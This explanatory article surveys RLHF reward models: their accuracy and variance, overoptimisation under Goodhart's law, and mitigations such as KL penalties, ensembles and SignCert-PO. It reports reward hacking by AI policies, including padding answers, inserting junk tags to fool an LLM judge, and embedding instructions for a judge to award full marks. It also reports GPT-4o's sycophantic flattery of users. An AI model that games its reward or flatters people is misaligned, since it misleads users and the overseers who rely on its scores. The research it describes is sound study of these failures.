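OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI suggests that responses from reinforcement learning entered later supervised training data, which taught the models this habit again. It found many examples of the habit in the data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data.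 GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so for that model it added an instruction against mentioning goblins in Codex, its coding tool.

### Current accuracy, and why the starting model matters

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed RewardBench 2, now the best-known general test of reward models, to be harder than its predecessor. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. On most, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Five groups of prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

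For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used programs to check whether responses followed precise instructions, verified the mathematics by hand, and kept factual examples only when two language models agreed. Because they didn't use votes to decide which response was good, labeller disagreement doesn't limit scores on this test in the way it limits accuracy on InstructGPT's labels. The test measures whether a reward model recognises certain objective failures, which is only part of human judgement.

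The top score in 2025 was 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of Liu and colleagues' models. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Scores have improved modestly since then. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter language model a written evaluation procedure and tools such as a code checker. It scored 85.0%, or 86.0% with extra material for particular prompts. Without the procedure and tools, the same model scored 81.1%, less than the smaller Skywork model.

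A reward model with a high average score can still do badly on a particular kind of task. Chen and colleagues also report results on IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can rank responses by how well they follow instructions. The Skywork model's rankings had a correlation of 0.133 with the correct ones, where 0 is no relation and 1 is perfect agreement. Ignoring ties, it ordered about 57% of pairs correctly. Skill-RM reached 0.524, or about 76% of pairs. A developer whose users mostly give detailed instructions would therefore learn little from the Skywork model's 84.1% average. Other researchers have built tests for images, document retrieval, agents and law, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) concludes that results depend heavily on the task.

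Even a test that suits the task may not identify the best reward model for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. To find out why, Malik and colleagues compared two uses of a reward model. In one, best-of-N sampling, a fixed language model writes several responses and the reward model selects one. RewardBench 2 scores predicted performance at this task well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models.

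They then used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The table shows 14 of the reward models and leaves out three that were very poor.

| Starting model of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 responses | Policy after PPO |
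|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (nine reward models) | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B (two) | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three) | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models scored highest on RewardBench 2 and were the best at selecting responses, but they were the worst for PPO. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, while a Tulu-based reward model that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. This is surprising because the starting models, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training.

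Malik and colleagues recommend starting the reward model from the same family as the policy, and copying the recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model itself. If they are right, public reward models save developers less money than they seem to. But the evidence covers only one policy and three Llama-based reward models. The reward models trained only on Skywork data also did worse with PPO, although they started from Tulu, so the training prompts probably matter too.

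It's not clear why the starting model makes such a difference. In a separate experiment, Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each reward model ranked responses from its own model family slightly higher than the other reward models did. This learned bias doesn't obviously explain why a Llama-based reward model would fail to improve a Tulu policy. A better possible explanation is that the Llama-based models gave the Tulu policy's responses scores that were too similar for the policy to learn from.

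### Why an accurate reward model can be slow to learn from

Accuracy depends only on which of two responses has the higher score. It ignores how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the distance matters a great deal for reinforcement learning. They measure it with the reward variance, which for one prompt is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\right]$$

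where the average reward for the prompt is written as *r* with a bar. The variance is high when the responses that the policy is likely to write receive very different scores. Responses that the policy almost never writes hardly affect it.

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, W, X, Y and Z, in order of true quality. The policy writes each of the first three about a third of the time and almost never writes Z, which is gibberish. Two reward models score them on the same scale from 0 to 1:

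| Response | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| W (best) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Z (worst) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Accuracy on the six possible pairs** | **100%** | **83%** |
| **Reward variance for this policy** | **0.00007** | **0.107** |

Reward model A ranks every pair correctly, but nearly all of its scale goes to separating gibberish from everything else. Reward model B wrongly ranks X above W. The simplest kind of policy has one adjustable number for each response. Each training step changes that number in proportion to the response's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. For Y, this product is about −0.003 with A and −0.133 with B, so the policy moves away from Y 40 times as fast with B. With enough training, the policy would settle on W under A and on X, the second-best response, under B. If training stops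 early, as it usually does, B gives the better policy.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time the policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, averaged over the training prompts. In the example, B's variance is 1,600 times A's, so the minimum time is about 12 times as long with A. For the simple kind of policy above, they also prove that learning from a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can bring fast improvement if it scores a single good response far above all the others. Because the variance depends on the policy's responses, the best reward model for one policy can be the wrong choice for another, which fits what Malik and colleagues found.

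Multiplying A's scores by 40 would put the likely responses as far apart as they are with B, but it would also make small random errors in the scores 40 times larger. An occasional Z would score about 40 points below the rest and could dominate a whole batch. GRPO, in its usual form, divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread, which avoids having to choose a multiplier but still magnifies the errors. Razin and colleagues put all the reward models in their experiments on the same scale so that differences in units wouldn't affect their comparison of how well the models separate responses.

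In the main experiment, they trained policies with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model supplied the gold reward, the better standard used to check the score being optimised (the proxy reward). They trained five reward models on preferences that followed the gold reward, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by compressing the gold reward so that it kept the same rankings but had smaller gaps between scores.

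| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold reward, which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, raised the true gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative sign is weak evidence that accuracy hurts, because there were only a few reward models and the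 compressed gold reward was one of them. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

A reward model needs accuracy as well as high variance. When Razin and colleagues tried public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, so the gold reward did not rise to match. Accuracy also protects against the harm from longer training. For best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because selecting the top response requires only ranking the responses correctly. That would explain why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results so much better than PPO results. Generative reward models can similarly judge responses well without being as good for training.

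The second row of the table also shows that a fixed test set can mislead. That reward model was right on 76.2% of pairs from other models but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy it was meant to train. A developer who looked only at the first number would have chosen it over the reward model in the first row, which was more accurate on the policy's responses and gave them scores with twice the variance.

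## What happens when a policy is trained hard against an imperfect score?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. At first, the score and response quality usually improve together. With enough training, the policy writes more responses that the reward model overrates, and quality can fall while the score keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, which many researchers call reward hacking.

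### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues apply them to reward models.

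*Regressional Goodhart* comes from random error. For example, a labeller in a hurry may choose the worse of two summaries, and a reward model trained on such labels will overrate some summaries by chance. Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of a response with proxy reward *c* is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{proxy} = c] = c \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

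If quality and error have equal variances, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. The policy improves less than its score does, but a higher score still means a better response on average. This result depends on large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when large errors are common enough (the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than quality has), higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring responses.

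*Extremal Goodhart* happens when the policy writes responses outside the range the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns to score answers by length, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments.

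In *causal Goodhart*, the reward model scores a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Length is also an example of this, because a policy can raise its score by padding its answers. The padding doesn't improve the answers even at ordinary lengths, whereas in the extremal case added length does help within that range.

In *adversarial Goodhart*, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. For example, an answer might include an instruction telling an AI judge to give it full marks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the ways a capable policy can exploit its judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

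It can be hard to tell which kind is occurring. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with half a billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems, using a language model as the judge. The policy began to fill its answers with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to score them too highly. This is probably better classed as extremal, since the judge was scoring text unlike its usual input. It resembles an adversarial case, but a policy can find such a trick by trial and error without understanding the judge.

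### Replacing people with a gold reward model

To measure overoptimisation, Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model, so they did not have to pay people to judge responses throughout training.

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had a policy write pairs of responses, labeled 100,000 of these pairs with the gold model, and set aside 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used PPO, usually without a KL penalty, to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and scored its responses with the gold model during training. They also tested best-of-N sampling. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward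 continued to rise.

One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a small proxy reward model selected as the number of candidates increased.

| Number of candidates | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
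| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored the correct answer, a sponge, highest among ten candidates, but among 1,000 it scored a tornado highest. Results for one question are noisy, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. The last row also shows that the gold model is an imperfect substitute for a human judge, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

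The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the labels it learned from, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned to fool its labellers by only appearing to grasp a ball. The proxies were also GPT-3 models, like the gold model, which may have made its labels easier to predict than people's would be. For both reasons, overoptimisation could be worse with human labels.

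The RLHF Book describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. A policy trained against one reward model also scored higher on the other, but only up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, further gains on the first no longer carried over to the second.

### How far a policy can go before quality falls

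Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the gold reward during reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here *R* is the policy's average gold reward, on a scale where the initial policy scores 0 and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. A larger α increases the gain per unit of distance, and a larger β makes that gain shrink faster as the distance grows.

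At the peak, the slope of this curve is zero. Differentiating gives

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

At this distance log *d* equals α/β − 1, and putting that back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

$$R(d^{*}) = d^{*}\big(\alpha - (\alpha - \beta)\big) = \beta d^{*}$$

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, where *d* = *e* (about 2.72) and the KL divergence is 7.4. If β falls to 0.4, perhaps because the developer has collected more preference data, the peak rises to 1.79 and occurs at a KL divergence of 20.1. This 20% reduction in β raises the best possible reward by 32% and lets the KL divergence grow 2.7 times as large before the gold reward starts to fall.

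| KL divergence | Gold reward with β = 0.5 | Gold reward with β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | **1.36** | 1.63 |
| 20.1 | 1.12 | **1.79** |
| 54.6 | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| 148.4 | −3.05 | 0.00 |

The gain falls to zero at *e* times the distance at which it peaks, whatever the values of α and β. Without a KL penalty, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the formula holds that far, a run that produces its best policy after 1,000 steps will have lost its entire gain after about 2,700.

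Gao and colleagues had no deep theoretical basis for the formula. They chose it because it fitted and extrapolated best of the several they tried. It must be wrong very close to the starting point, where its slope approaches infinity. For best-of-N sampling they fitted a different formula, *R* = *d*(α − β*d*), to results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The KL divergence at the peak also doesn't transfer between methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement.

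"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests interpreting the constants α and β in terms of Goodhart's law. On this reading, regressional Goodhart makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy reward, so the policy's true reward rises less than its proxy reward. Extremal Goodhart is mostly responsible for β, and therefore for the eventual decline in true reward. This fits the fact that normally distributed noise can't cause a decline on its own.

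The proxy reward keeps rising after the policy's actual quality peaks, so a developer needs a more accurate measure to find the peak, such as new human comparisons of outputs from several saved versions of the policy.

### What the KL penalty does

The obvious precaution is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the SFT model. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from that model. Like early stopping, a stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, but its responses there were no better than those of an unpenalised policy at the same distance. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings. The RLHF Book says the opposite, that a stronger penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance.

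The KL penalty is likely to help little because it measures how unusual the policy's responses are, not how bad they are. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that a policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference model already uses them. Suppose 5% of the SFT model's responses flatter the user, and training produces a policy that writes only such responses, in the same proportions. The KL divergence is log 20, or about 3. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the penalty is 0.06, which is tiny compared with the differences in score between responses. A very large coefficient would prevent the collapse but would penalise useful changes just as heavily.

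Later experiments show that the penalty can do more than early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies of three sizes to follow instructions and used each run's win rate during training to decide when to stop it early. If the penalty were equivalent to early stopping, it should have made no difference. The table shows how often a judge preferred each policy's responses to reference responses.

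| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helped at every size. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, since Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength for each model, but tuning probably doesn't explain all of the 8.6-point advantage for the largest policy.

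Ackermann and colleagues' own method, gradient regularisation, did better still. It steers training away from policies whose score would change sharply if their parameters changed slightly. The idea is that a reward model's mistakes often form narrow peaks, where a small change in formatting earns a much higher score. The method would not help with a mistake that covers a broad range of responses, and they acknowledge that it could even draw the policy towards one.

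Their mathematics experiments suggest that a KL penalty is valuable when the policy can fool whatever computes the reward, and mostly a hindrance when it can't. With a language model as the judge, training without a penalty reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with one raised it to 55.5%. When a program checked the answers instead, the policy reached 72.9% without a penalty and 72.4% with one, and a smaller policy did clearly worse with the penalty.

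That would explain why several developers have dropped the penalty when training with verifiable rewards. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites examples and calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing the proxy.

### Using several reward models at once

Another approach is to train several reward models on the same preference data and distrust responses on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

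Suppose the five reward models give one response scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 6.0, and all give another response 2.5. The first response has the higher average, 2.8 against 2.5, but only because one model gave it 6.0. Its lowest score is 1.9, and subtracting half the variance from its average leaves about 1.5. The second response still scores 2.5 under both cautious rules, so both favour it.

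Coste and colleagues used a set-up similar to Gao and colleagues', with a gold reward model of seven billion parameters, but flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-N sampling, the two cautious rules eliminated overoptimisation. With PPO, they only reduced it. Combining them with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which made the policy considerably worse.

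Ensembles of reward models fail when all their members make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested them on real human preferences. Policies trained for high-quality summaries still wrote too much, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote too little, and assistants overused formulaic answers. Every member scored these responses highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

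Greater variety among an ensemble's members helps somewhat. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and built a reward model from each. These ensembles worked better than ones whose members shared a pretrained model, but they take more compute to build and didn't eliminate the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding members can't solve it, because independent errors cancel out as the ensemble grows and the policy converges on whatever bias the members share.

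### Discounting scores that could easily be wrong

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes SignCert-PO, a newer method that works with a single reward model. GRPO makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely, so an error in the score does the most harm when it puts a response on the wrong side of that average. SignCert-PO estimates how easily this could happen.

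A typical reward model first turns a response into a list of numbers, *h*, and then computes the score as a weighted sum of them. SignCert-PO calculates the smallest change in these weights that would move response *j* to the other side of the average:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

For each response, SignCert-PO calculates Δ*ⱼ* by dividing the gap between the response's score and the group's average score by a measure of how much the response's list of numbers differs from the group's average list. It multiplies the response's influence on the update by 1 − ε/Δ*ⱼ*, where ε sets the level of caution. A response with Δ*ⱼ* equal to 2ε keeps half its influence. When Δ*ⱼ* is smaller than ε, the factor is negative, which reverses the direction in which the score would otherwise push the response.

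Ono and colleagues measured how often a gold judge preferred each policy's responses to reference responses:

| Policy and task | SFT model | Ordinary GRPO variant | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
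| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Qwen 3B, instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On instructions, ordinary training left both policies worse than the SFT models they started from, while SignCert-PO improved them. The largest gain was for Pythia 1B, where even stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a lower gold reward than SignCert-PO reached at the end. SignCert-PO added almost nothing to the training time. It made no real difference for Qwen 1.5B on summaries, where a rival method, BSPO, reached 78.3%.

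The poor results for ensembles are hard to reconcile with those of Coste and colleagues, whose cautious ensembles always matched or beat a single reward model. Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models to keep the total size equal, which put the ensemble at a disadvantage, but the ensemble still did poorly for Pythia 1B when its members were larger. Ensembles may be less dependable than the earlier experiments suggested.

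SignCert-PO has limits too. When the KL coefficient was 0.001 instead of 0.01, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, so the method supplements a KL penalty rather than replacing it. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings using the gold judge's verdicts, which a developer could do only by paying for a lot of human evaluation. And if a reward model is confidently wrong, as it might be about flattery, a small change in its weights won't reveal the mistake.

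### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot going wrong in this way is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI started releasing it on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published two explanations in 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May. It confirms that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

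OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes "may have played a part" in combination. It believed the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably made things worse because they sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI doesn't report how heavily it weighted the new signal or give results for a version trained without it. It also doesn't say whether a learned reward model predicted the ratings or training used them in some other way.

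*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article, reported that OpenAI had blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on overtraining with thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and that this signal had weakened the other reward models. However, OpenAI had attributed the weakening to all the changes in the update combined. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took the update to be the first time OpenAI had used a reward based on thumbs data, and said that using such data was risky. He may be right that it was the first time, but OpenAI's first statement describes these ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models' behaviour.

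The episode fits causal Goodhart quite well, because flattery wins people's approval without making an answer better. It is weaker evidence for the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, because OpenAI didn't report how quality changed during training.

It also shows how hard such a problem can be to notice. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. An ensemble of reward models trained on user ratings would probably have missed the problem too, since the users in the trial responded well.

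## Does it matter if the reward model is smaller than the policy?

A larger reward model should make fewer mistakes for a policy to exploit, but OpenAI chose one with only six billion parameters to train InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy. OpenAI had also tried reward models with 175 billion parameters, which could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons. However, their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for the value model, and using them would have roughly doubled the memory PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies, although OpenAI didn't publish the figures.

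OpenAI also used the same reward model to train policies with 1.3 billion and six billion parameters, partly to make the policies easier to compare. The reward model was larger than one of InstructGPT's policies, the same size as another and much smaller than the third.

### How a knowledge gap could reward invented facts

In 2023, Meta instead started its reward models for Llama 2 from checkpoints of the chat model, so that both would have the same knowledge. Meta warned that otherwise the reward model might favour hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up.

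For example, suppose users ask who designed various obscure bridges. In each preference pair, one response names a designer and the other admits to not knowing. Labellers look up the answer. They prefer a correct name to the admission 90% of the time, and the admission to a wrong name 80% of the time. A reward model that contains the relevant facts can learn to score correct names 2.2 points above the admission and wrong names 1.4 points below it.

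A reward model without those facts can't distinguish correct names from wrong ones. If three quarters of the names in the preference data are correct, labellers choose the name in 72.5% of all pairs, and the reward model learns to score any name about 1 point above the admission. A policy trained against it is rewarded for inventing a name whenever it lacks the right one, and gets no extra reward for giving the right name instead of a wrong one.

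Meta reported no experiment that tested this. Parameter count is also only a rough guide to a model's knowledge, since a small recent model can contain facts that an older, larger one lacks. Starting the reward model from the policy's checkpoint helps only with facts the policy has. If neither model has information about a bridge, the reward model will still favour an invented name. A reward model with more knowledge than the policy would do better, which is a reason to make it larger than the policy.

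Whether a larger reward model is better for any policy is a separate question from whether its size relative to the policy matters. If relative size matters, six billion parameters might be plenty for a small policy but too few for a very large one. Researchers can answer the first question by varying the reward model's size while keeping the policy fixed, but to answer the second they have to vary the policy's size too.

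### Whether a larger reward model helps

Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and trained reward models of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the constant α was about the same for every size. But β, which determines how quickly the gains shrink as the policy moves away from its starting point, fell steadily as the reward model grew. With a larger reward model, the policy could therefore train for longer before its gold reward peaked, and the peak was higher.

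Gao and colleagues tested reward models with three million to three billion parameters, or from 1/400 to two and a half times the policy's size. Results improved smoothly as the reward model grew, which suggests that there is no sudden change when it reaches the policy's size. Size may help mainly by making the reward model fit preferences better. They found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust, even when one was smaller and had learned from more data.

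Newer models show a similar pattern. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a training recipe from NVIDIA. They trained all four on 82,000 preference pairs, then used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. Accuracy on the first version of RewardBench rose from 92.0% for the smallest reward model to 95.2% for the largest, so the largest made about 40% fewer errors.

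The policies were then tested on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to difficult user requests. With "style control", which adjusts the scores for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter reward model produced the best policy. The policy trained with the smallest reward model scored much better without this adjustment, because it had learned to raise its reward by writing longer responses. With the largest reward model, response lengths were far more stable and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher, while results on code differed by less than 1%.

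The smallest reward model in this comparison was as large as the policy, and the policy still exploited it.

Wang and colleagues also needed several techniques to keep training stable with the smallest reward model. A KL penalty alone gave them 350 usable steps before training collapsed. They extended this to 950 steps by changing how they averaged the loss, which discouraged long responses, and by squeezing the rewards into a range from −1 to 1. The policy's ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8, but only from 43.1 to 45.8 with style control, so part of the gain was probably still due to style.

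With the largest reward model, a policy scored 91.0 without any of these techniques and 90.0 with all of them. But that test used a different and much stronger policy, so the size of the reward model may not be the only reason the techniques became unnecessary.

A larger starting model does not always make a better reward model. Wang and colleagues reached at most 91.7% accuracy when they started from Qwen3-14B, a model built mainly for reasoning, compared with 92.0% from an older general-purpose model half the size.

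Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found smaller gains. They trained a nine-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using reward models of two sizes and sampling either 4 or 16 responses to each prompt. The table shows the policy's average score on five tests of mathematics, science, code and general knowledge.

| Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
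| None (SFT model) | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

With four responses per prompt, the larger reward model raised the score by 2.8 points and the smaller one by 1.6. Sampling four times as many responses and scoring them with the smaller reward model made up more than half of the difference. This probably takes more compute than using the larger reward model, because generating responses takes much longer than scoring them.

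On AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of open-ended requests, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have learned the noise in the preference data. They trained their reward models on a mixture of human preferences and solutions marked as correct or incorrect, so the extra parameters may instead have helped mostly with recognising correct solutions. The result conflicts with *Nemotron-Cascade*, where the largest reward model was best for open-ended requests. The two studies used different data, models and benchmarks, and it's not clear which difference explains the conflict.

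The newest evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, in which Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write short stories. Their generative reward models, called judges here, each compared two stories and named the better one. The judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Some gave only a verdict (answer-only judges), while others wrote out their reasoning first (reasoning judges).

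Raychev and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to predict which of two stories received more votes on Reddit, then trained smaller judges on its verdicts. They trained the policy with online DPO, in which the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a smaller judge chose between them, and DPO updated the policy on the resulting pair. Every ten steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories. They had the gold judge compare these stories and used the results to give each version of the policy an Elo rating.

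With a four-billion-parameter policy, the average of the five highest ratings rose as the answer-only judge grew:

| Answer-only judge | Average of the policy's five highest Elo ratings |
|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 1467 |
| 8 billion parameters | 1513 |
| 14 billion parameters | 1630 |

The gains continued even when the judge had more than three times as many parameters as the policy. A lead of 163 points means the gold judge would choose a story from the last policy over one from the first about 72% of the time. Reasoning judges also tended to improve with size, but less consistently. The one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

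In the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Raychev and colleagues, the proxies learned from a gold model of the same family, so a larger proxy may imitate that model better without getting closer to human judgement. *Nemotron-Cascade* is less exposed to this problem because more than half of its preference pairs came from human annotators and a separate benchmark measured the results, but it still relied on a language model to judge the responses. A larger reward model probably helps, but how much it benefits human readers is uncertain.

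### Whether the ratio of sizes matters

An experiment by Gao and colleagues didn't show a larger policy exploiting the same reward model more than a smaller one. They had expected more exploitation, which should occur if the policy's size relative to the reward model matters. They trained policies with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters against a reward model with 12 million. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same.

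Gao and colleagues saw similar results with a reward model of three billion parameters, which was larger than one policy and half the size of the other. They suggest that a larger policy may start out better at imitating the human demonstrations but be no better at finding high-scoring responses during reinforcement learning. However, they tested only two policy sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

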